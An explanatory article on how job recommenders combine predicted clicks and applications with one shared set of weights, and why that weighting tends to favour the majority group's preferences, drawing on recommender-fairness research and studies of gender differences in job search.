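# How one set of weights in a job recommender can favour the majority group's preferences

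## How does a job recommender combine its predictions, and who sets the weights?

A job recommender decides which advertisements each user of a job site sees, and in what order. LinkedIn, Indeed and a number of public employment services run one. Most recommenders work from predictions about behaviour, such as how likely a user is to click on an advertisement or apply for the job. To rank the jobs, a site that makes several predictions has to combine them into one number per job. Many of the largest platforms multiply each prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and add up the results. They usually use the same weights for every user and choose them to raise some average across the whole site. People who want different things from a job site therefore get lists built on the same trade-off, which may suit the largest group of users better than it suits anyone else.

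### From millions of advertisements to one list

*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, using a job site as its running example. The system first uses fast, fairly crude retrieval methods to cut millions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. For each remaining job, it then estimates the probability that the user will view it, click on it or apply for it, with a separate model for each action. Finally, it multiplies each estimate by its weight, adds the results, and sorts the jobs by their totals.

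*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's current search system, which retrieves 1,000 candidates from a collection of up to 1.3 billion documents. A small language model then rescores the top 250, or only about 130 at busy times to save computing power. For job search, the model estimates how relevant a job is to the query and predicts five outcomes: click, apply, shortlist, dismiss and bad fit. *LiRank* (Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an older LinkedIn system whose job models predicted only the probability of a click and the probability of an application.

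With those two predictions the ranking score of a job is

score = (click weight × predicted probability of a click) + (apply weight × predicted probability of an application)

and a longer list of predictions just adds more terms. Hsu and colleagues put the usual number at ten or fewer. Sites often apply some rules of their own once the sum is done. On LinkedIn's feed of posts, for example, "additional business logic" follows the weighted ranking, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

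Some job recommenders rank jobs on a single prediction instead of a weighted sum. In its survey of existing systems, *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) lists CareerBuilder's as predicting only applications and one tested at the Swedish employment service as predicting only clicks, while Indeed's predicts both. Ranking on applications alone is equivalent to giving clicks a weight of zero.

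### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose a site gives clicks a weight of 1 and applications a weight of 5, so one expected application counts as much as five expected clicks. Take two invented jobs. Job A has an attractive title and a famous employer, and the models predict a 30% chance that a given user will click on it and a 2% chance that they will apply. Job B is duller but fits the user better, with a 12% chance of a click and a 5% chance of an application. Job A scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.40 and Job B scores 0.12 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.37, so A ranks first. If the site raises the application weight to 10, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.62, so B ranks first. The two jobs tie at a weight of 6, because A's lead on clicks (18 percentage points) is six times B's lead on applications (3 percentage points).

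Only the ratio matters. Doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves the order as it was.

The ratio is also misleading if a model's predicted probabilities are consistently too high or too low. If the apply model gives half the true probability, a weight of 5 works like a weight of 2.5. This is a practical problem because models tend to be worst at predicting rare actions. In LinkedIn's search for people rather than jobs, Borisyuk and colleagues found that ordinary training pushed the predicted probabilities of rare actions, such as sending a message, towards zero. Changing the training examples made those predictions about five times larger on average and left the quality of each ranking, taken alone, about the same. Using the new model without adjusting the weights would have made a message count for about five times as much as before. LinkedIn adds a calibration step, which adjusts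 the raw scores to match how often people actually take the predicted action.

The best-known examples of such exchange rates come from social media. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Facebook's staff later found that the high weight on the angry reaction had increased misinformation and toxic content. Leaked TikTok documents show the same kind of formula, with separate weights for likes, comments, plays and playing time. Twitter published the weights it used for ten behaviours.

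LinkedIn's 2026 paper on its job recommender reports training weights of 0.4 for clicks, 0.4 for applications, 0.1 for dismissals, and 0.05 each for shortlisting and bad fit. These weights control how much each kind of error counts while the model is learning, and so how accurate each prediction becomes. Compared with equal weights, they made the model slightly better at predicting clicks and applications and slightly worse at predicting bad fits. They don't show how much LinkedIn values an application relative to a click when it sorts the list.

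### How companies choose the numbers

For the most part, employees choose the weights. According to Milli and colleagues, they do so using A/B tests (randomised experiments that compare versions of a product on live users), user surveys and their own judgement. Live tests matter more for setting weights than for building the prediction models. A company can check a click model against last month's clicks, but it can't reliably tell from those records how people would have responded to a list in a different order.

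LinkedIn's engineers adjusted the weights in its old people-search formulas by hand over several years and several A/B tests, according to *Personalized Expertise Search at LinkedIn* (2016). Those weights applied to features of a profile rather than to predicted actions, but the tuning process was much the same. When LinkedIn replaced the formulas with a machine-learned function, the rate at which recruiters clicked on the top result rose by 31%, which suggests that the hand-tuned weights were far from optimal. Companies still set weights by hand. The hiring platform in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) ranked candidates for employers by a hand-tuned weighted sum of a language model's judgements until its engineers tested a replacement. *SurvEval* (Yan and Li, 2025), from the finance company Credit Karma, also defines an item's value as a sum with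 manually specified weights, and leaves weights that adapt to the user for future work.

Setting the weights by hand gets harder as components are added, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. *piRank* (2022) describes a Facebook search system that had about 20 components when its engineers stopped tuning them jointly by hand. They switched to an automatic search that scored candidate settings on offline data.

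Bayesian optimisation is the more refined version of that idea, and it works on live users. Engineers try a handful of weight settings and record the metric they care about for each. A statistical model, commonly a Gaussian process, then fits a smooth surface through the noisy results. For any setting that nobody has tried yet, the surface gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty. In the classic version, the next setting to test is the one with the highest expected improvement:

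expected improvement = average of max(0, result at the new setting − best result so far)

where the average runs over everything the surface allows as possible. A setting can do well on this measure because the model expects it to be good, or because the model knows little about it and it might turn out to be very good. The company tests it, adds the result, refits the surface and goes round again. Hsu and colleagues name Meta and LinkedIn as companies that use the method.

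The most detailed recent account comes from Instagram, which is a social feed rather than a job recommender. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instagram scores posts with a weighted sum of predicted actions, although the live version also multiplies some groups of terms. Instagram tunes the weights against a few headline company metrics, using Bayesian optimisation on live traffic. The tuning never really stops, because the formula is stored as configuration, so engineers can add or remove a term within hours, and each new term shifts the best values for all the others. One term raised the number of sessions (separate visits to the app) by 0.066% at launch, but after eight weeks of retuning its effect on sessions was too small to distinguish from zero.

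Even with an optimiser, people still have to judge many trade-offs. Instagram's staff, for example, approved one term because it raised a measure of interest in recommended posts by 0.63%, though it also cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

Somebody also has to choose the metric, and this probably affects the weights more than the choice of search method does. For the six Instagram terms that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the main metric was usually sessions. For its job products, LinkedIn's 2024 paper reports the total number of qualified applications and a measure of clicks on promoted jobs, both added up over all users. An optimiser that maximises qualified applications will tend to give applications a high weight, while one that maximises clicks may not.

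### The French employment service's weights

Job sites seldom publish their weights. An exception of sorts comes from France, where the public employment service matches job seekers to vacancies by comparing what each person has asked for, and can offer, with what the vacancy offers and requires. Bied and colleagues, who worked with the service, give the weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
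| Occupation | 0.332 |
| Skills in the occupation | 0.332 |
| Geographic mobility | 0.1 |
| Reservation wage (the lowest pay the person will accept) | 0.066 |
| Diploma | 0.033 |
| Working hours | 0.033 |
| Driving licence | 0.033 |
| Languages | 0.033 |
| Years of experience in the occupation | 0.033 |
| Duration and type of contract | 0.003 |

Each criterion gets a mark between 0 and 1 for how well the person and the vacancy match on it, and the score is the weighted sum of these marks. This description is slightly simplified, because the live system grades some criteria more smoothly and can rule out vacancies based on geography.

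These weights set the same trade-offs between match criteria for everyone. A perfect match on occupation counts five times as much as a perfect match on pay and about 110 times as much as a perfect match on contract type. Contract type has a weight of 0.003 both for a single parent who needs a permanent contract more than a particular trade and for a student looking for summer work. They can change the criteria they enter, but not how much each criterion counts. Because these weights apply to match criteria, they don't show how much a click counts relative to an application.

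The choice of formula seems to matter quite a lot. The researchers compared this score with a machine-learning model trained on past hires. On average, the hiring model's top vacancy ranked 2,027th by the search criteria, and the top vacancy by the search criteria ranked 4,403rd in the hiring model's order. They then ran a field experiment with 18,947 job seekers, who responded better to lists that combined the two rankings than to lists based on either one.

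Their work also casts some doubt on adding the predictions together. In their model of job search, the value of seeing a vacancy is the chance that an application succeeds multiplied by what the person stands to gain from applying. Seeing a wonderful job that the person has no chance of getting is therefore worth nothing, but a weighted sum would still add points for the job's appeal.

### Why everybody gets the same weights

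Weighted sums remain in use largely because people can understand them. Milli and colleagues make this point about linear weights in general, arguing that designers can understand the effect of changing a weight but could not do the same with a fully learned formula. A single set of weights is also easier to understand than a thousand sets. If the list starts to fill up with clickbait, an engineer knows which weight to lower and can raise it again the next day.

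Fitting weights to each person would also take data that most people never produce. In Instagram's records, the viewer's rate of liking posts was zero for only 6% of the posts shown, but the rate of following accounts was zero for 71%, and the rate of sharing posts outside the app was zero for 89%. Job applications are presumably more like follows and shares than likes, since few people apply for jobs as often as they like photographs, and many stop applying once they find a job.

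Noise also makes it hard to tell which weights work best. In the Instagram experiments, each version of the formula got 3% of traffic and was measured over a week. Even with that many users, the margin of error on sessions was about ±0.020%, while the versions differed by 0.05% at most. Dividing such a test among ten equal groups of users, to find the best weights for each, would multiply each group's margin by the square root of ten, to roughly ±0.063%, which is larger than any difference in the study. Smaller sites have wider margins. When the hiring platform in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* tested its new ranking, applications rose by 5.68%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 11%.

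Companies also have legal concerns. Hsu and colleagues say that a single global set of weights is common practice because setting weights by demographic group raises concerns about disparate treatment, the US term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

A recommender does not have to use a single setting for everything. Facebook's search gave people, groups, pages and photos their own weights, so "global" usually means one set for all users of one product. LinkedIn went further and used experimental data to set different daily notification limits for different cohorts of members, as *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) describes. Instagram now has some terms that compare a prediction with the viewer's own past habits, but the weights on those terms are the same for everyone.

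A nurse and a welder who open the same site see different jobs even if the site uses the same weights for both, because retrieval finds different candidate jobs for them and the models predict different behaviour. The ranking is personalised through these predictions, and LinkedIn's models rely heavily on information about the member to make them. Borisyuk and colleagues started with a model that used only the query and the job, then added the text of the member's profile, and then a history of the jobs the member had looked at. The model's click predictions improved noticeably with each addition.

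The predictions don't include how much a person cares about one outcome compared with another. In the example of the two invented jobs, two users could have such similar profiles that the models give them identical probabilities. One is browsing and values an application as much as three clicks. The other needs work by the end of the month and values an application as much as ten clicks. The second user should see job B first by her own weighting, but the site counts an application as five clicks for everyone, so both users see job A first.

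## How does a single weighting come to favour the majority?

If a site picks the single weighting of clicks and applications that gives the best average result, the outcome depends on how many users lean each way and how much each of them has at stake. Hsu and colleagues model this mathematically. In their running example, one demographic group likes attractive-sounding jobs, the kind people click on, while another prefers jobs that fit their background, the kind people apply for. They assume this difference rather than measure it.

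### Same profile, different preferences

In the model, each user belongs to a group and has a set of features, such as industry, interests and past behaviour on the site. The recommender uses the features but not the group, and shows the job with the highest weighted sum of predictions. What the user gains from that job depends on the group's own weights:

utility for group g = expected value of (g's ideal click weight × click + g's ideal apply weight × application)

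Here "click" is 1 if the user actually clicks on the job and 0 otherwise, and "application" is defined the same way. The ideal weights are therefore both the ones the group would choose for the ranking and the ones that measure how much the group gets out of it.

Hsu and colleagues assume that two users with the same features are equally likely to click on a given job and equally likely to apply for it, whatever their groups. Such users differ only in how much they value a click or an application. This assumption usefully separates the effect of the weights from the effect of bad predictions, but it's hard to accept literally, because people who care more about applications presumably make more of them. Hsu and colleagues themselves suggest elsewhere in the paper that groups may respond differently to the same advertisement despite similar backgrounds.

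Given the assumption, they prove as a lemma that a site can't do better for a group than to rank jobs by that group's ideal weights, as long as the site's predictions are calibrated, meaning that they match how often people really take each action. With calibrated predictions, a job's expected utility to the group is the sum of its predictions, each multiplied by the group's ideal weight for that action. This sum is also the score the site would compute if it ranked with those weights, so the job with the top score also has the highest expected utility.

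Only the ratio of the weights matters, so "ideal weights" means ideal proportions. The lemma holds only if every weight is positive and retrieval has some chance of finding each job that the models could score.

### Two jobs and two groups

An invented example has two jobs and two groups of users with identical features. The majority, 80% of users, weights clicks at 0.6 and applications at 0.4, while the minority weights them at 0.1 and 0.9.

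| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Worth to the majority | Worth to the minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.196 | 0.066 | 0.170 |
| Job B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.125 |

Job A is worth 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.196 to a majority user, and the other figures are calculated the same way. The majority is better off with A and the minority with B. If the site has to show everyone the same job, A has a much higher average value across users. Showing A gives majority users their best job but gives minority users a value of 0.066 instead of 0.105, a loss of 37%, even though the predictions are perfectly accurate for both groups.

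Each user in the click-leaning majority gains 0.066 from seeing A rather than B, and each minority user loses 0.039. A therefore has the higher average whenever the click-leaning group makes up more than 0.039 / (0.066 + 0.039), or about 37%, of users, which is well below its current 80%. (The match with the 37% loss is a coincidence.) If the click-leaning group were 40% of users, the other 60% would be better off with B, but A would still have the higher average, 0.118 to 0.115. The average depends on how much each user gains or loses as well as how many users are in each group, so it usually favours the larger group but can favour a smaller one with more at stake.

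The example probably overstates the harm, because the model covers only the top job. On a real site, B would appear just below A, and a determined user would scroll down to it.

A longer list doesn't remove the problem. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) analyses a system that recommends several items at once and ignores all information about the current user. In one of its constructions, two thirds of users belong to the majority group and one third to the minority. Some items are equally valuable to everyone, some only to the majority and some only to the minority. Suppose the list has ten places, and there are seven items of the first kind and three of each of the others. The list with the highest average value contains the seven common items and all three majority items. Majority users get ten items they value and minority users get seven, so the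 average across all users is nine.

Each of the three contested places adds more to the average if it goes to the larger group, so the larger group gets all of them. Dividing the places in proportion, with two for the majority and one for the minority, might seem fairer, but it gives a lower average of about 8.7.

Ling and Ziani also prove that learning doesn't help. They measure regret, the total value a system has failed to deliver compared with perfectly personalised lists. A good learning algorithm normally makes fewer mistakes as it collects data, so its regret grows more and more slowly. If a system ignores group membership, its regret keeps growing at a steady rate as long as the best list on average is the wrong list for some group. Job recommenders do use information about the current user, so the result applies only to users who can't be told apart by that information, like those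 in Hsu and colleagues' model.

### A lopsided compromise

With only two jobs, the ranking fully matches one group's preference. Over many users and many pairs of jobs, the best shared weighting is usually a compromise, but it is much closer to the majority's ideal.

Since utility is a weighted sum, a job's average utility across the two groups equals its score under the average of their ideal weights. Here the average click weight is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for applications. If the two groups have the same mix of features, no other shared weighting gives a higher average utility. This click weight is 0.1 below the majority's ideal and 0.4 above the minority's.

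How much that hurts each group depends on the jobs. A scores 0.15 higher than B on clicks and 0.06 lower on applications, so the two tie at a click weight of 0.06 / (0.15 + 0.06), or about 0.29. Any higher click weight puts A first. Other pairs tie at other weights, and the groups disagree only about pairs that tie between 0.1 and 0.6. A shared click weight of 0.5 gives the majority's preferred order for pairs that tie between 0.1 and 0.5, and the minority's for pairs that tie between 0.5 and 0.6. If the tie points are spread evenly over the range, the ranking follows the majority's preference for four fifths of the disputed pairs, the same as the majority's share of users.

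The disputes the minority loses also tend to matter more. A user who sees the wrong job of a pair loses little if the pair ties close to the user's own ideal weight, and a lot if it ties far away. Adding up over evenly spread tie points, a user's loss grows with the square of the distance between the shared weight and the ideal. The site's total loss is then proportional to

0.8 × (w − 0.6)² + 0.2 × (w − 0.1)²

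where w is the shared click weight. This is smallest at the population mean, 0.5. At that point each minority user loses 0.4² = 0.16 and each majority user loses 0.1² = 0.01, so a minority user loses 16 times as much. One fifth of the users bear four fifths of the total loss.

If the majority's share of users is p, each minority user loses (p / (1 − p))² times as much as each majority user, which is 2.25 times as much at a 60/40 split and 81 times as much at 90/10. The distance between the groups' ideal weights affects the size of everyone's loss but not this ratio.

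With a different loss function, the minority may get no concession at all. Suppose each user's loss grows in proportion to the distance itself, so that the total is

0.8 × |w − 0.6| + 0.2 × |w − 0.1|

Lowering the click weight by 0.01 from the majority's ideal of 0.6 adds 0.008 to the majority's part of the total loss and takes only 0.002 off the minority's. Any larger reduction also raises the total, so the best shared weight is 0.6. The same would be true with a majority of 51%, because minimising absolute loss gives the median user's ideal weight, and with two groups the median user always belongs to the larger one. Minimising squared loss would give the mean instead.

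Squared loss is probably the better guide for a site with many closely matched jobs, where a small change in the weights only reorders jobs that were nearly tied. A user with few good options may be closer to the two-job example, where a small change either does nothing or changes the whole outcome.

The imbalance could reinforce itself over time. Hsu and colleagues treat each visit as independent, which they call a major limitation because a single bad experience can drive a user away. If half of the minority users in the example left the site, the majority's share would rise from 80% to about 89%, and the best average weight on clicks would rise from 0.5 to about 0.54. Under squared loss, each remaining minority user would then lose 64 times as much as each majority user.

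### The metric has to reflect what users value

So far the site has been maximising utility. Real companies instead maximise something they can count, which matters more than it might seem.

Suppose the site tunes its weights to get as many applications as possible. Job B then ranks first, by 0.10 to 0.04, and the 80% majority gets the job it likes less. If the site tunes for clicks instead, job A ranks first even if 95% of users would rather have B. Group sizes don't matter in either case, because the model predicts the same behaviour for users with the same features, so the expected number of clicks or applications is the same whether those users belong to the majority or the minority. The company's choice of metric determines the weights, which may suit the majority, the minority or nobody.

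The weights move towards the majority's ideal only if the metric responds to what users value. Satisfaction surveys probably do, and so do return visits, since people come back to a job site they find useful. Hsu and colleagues describe hiring as the ultimate goal of a job recommender, but a count of hires would favour the majority's preferences only if the jobs users saw affected hires differently in the two groups.

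When the metric does respond in this way, ordinary tuning is enough to favour the majority. Bayesian optimisation receives one number for each setting it tries, and in the example four fifths of that number comes from majority users. A setting that helps them slightly and hurts the minority badly can still score well. In Hsu and colleagues' simulations, which also use an 80/20 split, standard tools move towards the majority's preferences.

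A group's influence on the weighting depends on its share of what the metric counts, which may differ from its share of users. If two groups are the same size but one visits four times as often, that group supplies 80% of the visits, and a site that averages over visits would treat it as an 80% majority. Employed people who browse all year could easily outweigh unemployed people who search hard for two months and leave.

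Some companies might instead learn a shared weighting from people's choices between pairs of options. This doesn't reliably favour the majority either, at least in the related problem of training language models on human judgements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reviews results on scores that, like a job recommender's, are weighted sums with the same weights for everyone. The standard way to fit such weights is to minimise a penalty for every comparison the score gets wrong. Earlier researchers proved that the fitted score can rank one answer above another even when most people, or all of them, prefer the second.

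Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single weighting can favour the majority because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once. Comparisons that are numerous or involve large differences in the features can dominate the fit, and the resulting weights may reverse a preference that everyone shares. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a different fitting method on real people's judgements and found 16% fewer violations of majority and unanimous preferences than with the standard fit.

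Minority users can also get poor recommendations because the system's predictions are less accurate for them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a system that explores little, with a majority that likes popular items and a minority that likes niche ones. The system learns too little about the minority's tastes and recommends them popular items they don't like. More exploration could improve those predictions, but it wouldn't help the minority in the two-job example, where the predictions are already right.

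### A bound on the gap between groups

Hsu and colleagues then analyse the utility gap, the difference in average utility between the two groups. Part of the gap arises because the groups have different features. For example, a recommender might work better in construction, where men are more likely to work. To separate this from the effect of preferences, they compare the groups over a shared population, in which a set of features counts for a lot only if it is common in both groups. A field that employs 5% of each group counts for more than one that employs 10% of one group and 2% of the other.

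Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the gap that remains within this shared population. If the site uses one set of weights, the gap is at most the average, over users, of the following expression summed over all the actions:

|a₁ − a₀| × |Y − f| + |a − a₀| × f + |a − a₁| × f

For each action, a is the shared weight, a₁ and a₀ are the ideal weights of the majority and the minority, f is the prediction for the job shown, and Y is 1 if the user takes the action and 0 if not. The first term is the prediction error multiplied by how much the groups disagree about the action's importance. The other two terms measure how far the shared weight is from each group's ideal. Hsu and colleagues conclude that making each model accurate is necessary but not sufficient, because the last two terms remain no matter how good the predictions are.

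The conclusion is right, and the two-job example supports it. But the bound is not much use for choosing weights, because it is the same for an even compromise as for the majority's ideal weights. Suppose the site shows job A. With a shared click weight of 0.5, the distances to the two groups' ideals are 0.1 and 0.4. At the majority's ideal they are 0 and 0.5, and halfway between the ideals they are both 0.25. The sum is 0.5 for any weight between the two ideals. The application weights behave in the same way, so the last two terms come to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.17 anywhere in that range, as long as A stays on top. If the click weight falls below 0.29, these terms drop to 0.125, but only because the site now shows job B.

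For two users with the same features who see the same job, the true gap is the sum, over actions, of (a₁ − a₀) × Y. The shared weights, a, don't appear in this sum and affect the gap only by determining which job the site shows. The proof introduces them by adding and subtracting a, which splits a₁ − a₀ into (a₁ − a) and (a − a₀), and then taking absolute values.

The bound can therefore be large when there is no gap. If both groups wanted 0.1 on clicks and 0.9 on applications and the site used 0.5 for each, the last two terms would come to 0.27 for job A. The true gap would be zero, because the site would serve both groups equally badly. The bound also changes with the scale of the weights, even though the ranking doesn't. Setting both weights to 5 instead of 0.5 produces the same lists but raises the last two terms from 0.17 to 3.14.

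The first term also has a problem, because the theorem as stated takes the absolute value of each user's prediction error. Even a perfectly calibrated 30% prediction is off by 0.7 when a user clicks and by 0.3 when they don't, or 0.42 on average. These unavoidable errors bring the total bound for job A to 0.42, more than three times the true gap of 0.130. The paper's proof keeps the sign of the error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel and the first term is zero for calibrated models.

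The gap can shrink without helping the minority. If each group saw its own best job, the gap would be 0.196 − 0.105 = 0.091. If everyone saw B, the gap would fall to 0.025, but minority users would be no better off and majority users would be worse off.

### Whose utility counts for how much

All these comparisons between groups depend on the units chosen for the weights, which the users' behaviour does not determine. In the example, each group's weights add up to 1, which is only a convention, although it looks neutral. By the lemma, only the proportions between the weights affect a group's ranking, so the same preferences can equally well be written in other units. The site could count one application as 1 for everybody, or one click, or each user's best available job.

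| Unit | Share of users the click-leaning group needs for A to win | Gap when everyone sees A (majority minus minority) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 37% | +0.130 |
| One application = 1 | 21% | +0.417 |
| One click = 1 | 78% | −0.333 |
| User's best job = 1 | 52% | +0.371 |

Each group ranks the two jobs the same way in every row. A wins in all four rows with an 80% majority, but with a 75% majority it would lose in the row where one click counts as 1 for everyone. The gap also changes sign in that row, and the minority appears to be better served, because an application is worth nine clicks to its members, which inflates all their scores. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the average gap depends on scale. The minority's 37% loss does not depend on scale, because it compares minority users only with themselves.

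The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that adding up people's utilities makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for each person. Comparing how well off two people are, as the utility gap does, also requires their scales to have the same zero point. Hsu and colleagues' model sets that point by giving a value of zero to anyone who neither clicks nor applies. This choice is also debatable, because a week without a suitable vacancy is surely worse for someone out of work than for someone just browsing.

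Philosophers still disagree about how far social judgements need such comparisons. Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that the claim that they are necessary fails when read narrowly but should be accepted in a revised form. A company that maximises an average makes the comparison anyway, even if nobody there has thought about it.

Collecting more choices wouldn't necessarily help. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can choose between two options at the same rates and still differ in which option gives them more welfare on average. A population that is indifferent and one split between strong opposing preferences can both produce a 50/50 result. A job site has much the same difficulty, since an application looks the same in its records whether the applicant urgently needs work or is mildly curious.

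### When the conflict disappears

Two groups can want different things and still do equally well with one set of weights. If a job beats its rivals on both clicks and applications, it comes first under any positive weights. The groups can also agree on the best job when no job leads on both. If the chance of an application for job B were 5% instead of 10%, B would still be ahead of A on applications, but A would be the better job for both groups. For the minority, A would be worth 0.066 and B 0.060. Conflict is therefore rarer where the jobs that attract clicks also attract applications, and more common where flashy advertisements draw clicks from people who never apply.

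The conflict also disappears if the groups' ideal weights have the same proportions. The shared weights can still be wrong, but then they are wrong for both groups. Similarly, Ling and Ziani's proof of a lasting loss requires at least one group to do strictly better with a list other than the one that is best on average.

Even when groups agree on average, the people within them may not. Ling and Ziani allow people to belong to several groups at once. A list that suits women on average and older users on average may still be a poor list for older women. A group's ideal weights are an average over its members, so the larger part of the group can outweigh the smaller part in the same way.

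Sometimes an extra job resolves the conflict. If the site also had a job with a 28% chance of a click and a 9% chance of an application, both groups would prefer it to A and B, and the shared weights would put it first. A weaker compromise, job C, might have a 20% chance of a click and a 7% chance of an application. It would be worth 0.148 to the majority and 0.083 to the minority, so each group would prefer it to the other group's favourite. But A beats C at any click weight above 0.23, and B beats C at any click weight below 0.375. Every click weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so no set of weights puts C first.

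## Do demographic groups differ in what they want from job recommendations?

No published study appears to have measured ideal click and apply weights for men and women or any other demographic groups. Hsu and colleagues assume that groups differ, and none of their simulations uses data from a job site. Studies of behaviour have found that men and women click on similar numbers of jobs, but women apply less often after a click, and the jobs they apply for tend to pay less and be closer to home. Whether women would want a different weighting depends on why they apply less often, which researchers can't determine from a site's records. There is much less evidence on age.

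### Women click as much as men but apply less

In LinkedIn figures released in March 2019, men and women viewed about the same number of jobs, but women were 16% less likely to apply for a job they had viewed (World Economic Forum, *This is the strange paradox that stops women from applying for jobs*, 2019).

More recent figures come from *The Gender Pay Gap*, in which the job site JobLeads analysed 881,776 of its US users between October and December 2025. Men and women averaged almost the same number of clicks. Of the men who clicked on at least one job, 94% also applied for at least one, compared with 81% of the women. These are percentages of people, so someone who clicked 200 times and applied once counts as having applied. JobLeads also reports that men submitted 24% more applications than women. With equal clicks per user, women would have submitted 16% to 19% fewer applications per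 click than men, depending on whether the 24% compares totals or averages. This is close to LinkedIn's figure, although JobLeads guessed each user's gender from their first name.

The site found a similar gap among about 36,500 Canadian users, where 76% of men and 64% of women who clicked on a job went on to apply, according to Benefits Canada's *Canadian women have higher salary expectations than men*.

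Men don't seem more likely than women to look at jobs that pay above their stated salary range. On JobLeads, 31% of men and 30% of women did so, although Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, had suggested without data that men might be more likely to click optimistically on high-paying jobs. The median salary of the jobs women applied for was 15% lower than that of the jobs men applied for. Across all the jobs that users interacted with, the gap was 11%.

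Public data can't yet confirm these companies' figures. Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024) released *Fair Job*, a dataset of clicks on job advertisements, but it contains only a proxy for gender. It also deliberately leaves out some records unevenly to protect business information, so click rates calculated from it aren't the real ones.

How often people do something is a poor guide to how much they value it. Someone who applies for two jobs a month may care about each application far more than someone who applies for forty. So even if women click more and men apply more, that doesn't show that their ideal weights differ in the same way.

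### Men and women apply for different jobs

The best evidence on applications comes from Denmark, where unemployed people who claim insurance benefits have to record the jobs they apply for, wherever they found them. *The Gender Application Gap* (Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) linked these records to data on pay, education and employment history. It covered people who became unemployed between September 2015 and September 2017, recorded at least four applications and found work within a year. Compared with men of similar background, women applied for jobs whose typical wage was 4.5% lower. In a statistical decomposition, this difference in applications explained 72% of the gap in starting wages that remained after accounting for background.

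Women also sent a larger share of their applications to part-time jobs, jobs with a shorter commute and family-friendly firms, all of which tend to pay less. Fluchtmann and colleagues take this as evidence that men and women value these features differently, and find some signs of a link with motherhood, but they can't rule out other causes. The number of applications is even less informative about preferences, because claimants generally have to record 1.5 to 2 a week to keep their benefits.

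The same paper describes a 2021 French study by Le Barbanchon, Rathelot and Roulet that used the lowest wage and longest commute unemployed people said they would accept. Women gave lower figures than men for both, and the difference in how men and women valued commuting explained about 10% of the gender wage gap.

In another French study, *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) tested whether such differences remain when men and women state the same requirements. As part of an audit of a job recommender, they examined 169,325 applications from 12,515 job seekers who had found work. They controlled for qualifications and for search criteria such as pay, occupation, hours and maximum commuting time. Women still applied for jobs that were 4.3 kilometres closer, paid 1.2% less and involved 1.2 fewer hours a week than the jobs men applied for. Women were also 14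 percentage points less likely to apply in occupations where they make up under 20% of job seekers.

This is another reason to doubt Hsu and colleagues' assumption that people with the same features behave alike whatever their group. A recommender with more information might account for part of the difference. The one in the French audit, for example, also uses the number of children and the text of the CV.

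But the model's predictions, rather than the weights, should account for a preference for nearby jobs. If a woman wants a short commute, the model needs to predict that she will apply for nearby jobs and ignore distant ones. If it fails to, raising the apply weight won't help, because the same weight multiplies the predictions for near and distant jobs. Most of the research on gender and job search concerns preferences of this kind. It gives good reason to improve the predictions but offers very little evidence about how much a click is worth relative to an application.

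### What a ranking by hiring chances cost French job seekers

In one study, changing the ranking formula did affect groups unequally. In *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021) simulated two recommenders on past data for 60,299 job seekers and 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics in Rhône-Alpes. One recommender picked the vacancy with the highest preference score, a weighted match score modelled on the French employment service's. The other picked the vacancy with the highest predicted chance of a hire.

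Switching to hiring chances cut the number of applications the median job seeker needed for an even chance of getting a job from 54 to 12. But the average preference score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.38. Many of the recommended jobs paid less than the person's stated minimum or offered a shorter contract than they wanted.

Women's preference scores fell by 0.146 more than those of men with similar characteristics, which is more than a third of the average fall. Scores also fell more for experienced job seekers. Alfonso Naya and colleagues say that people with low geographical mobility were also among those who lost most, but the negative coefficient on mobility in their regression table (−0.183) seems to show the opposite, unless higher values of that variable mean less mobility. Age made little difference. Compared with what appears to be a reference group aged 35 to 44, scores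 fell by 0.008 more for younger people, 0.014 more for those aged 45 to 54, and 0.004 more for those aged 55 and over (not statistically significant).

Occupation and skills make up about two thirds of the preference score for everyone. A woman who happily changed occupation to get a permanent contract near her home would therefore be counted as having lost a lot. The 0.146 figure shows that ranking by hiring chances took women further from their recorded profile and criteria than it took men, but it doesn't measure how much they would have minded. The simulation also didn't compare click and apply weights, and it covered only one sector, in which women are probably a minority.

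### Why people click and don't apply

Somebody who reads an advertisement and moves on may not want the job. They may want it but lack the time to apply, or be unable to work the hours. Or they may expect the employer to turn them down. The 2023 audit by Bied and colleagues includes a simple model with room for all these reasons, in which a person applies if

gain from getting the job ≥ cost of applying / expected chance of getting it

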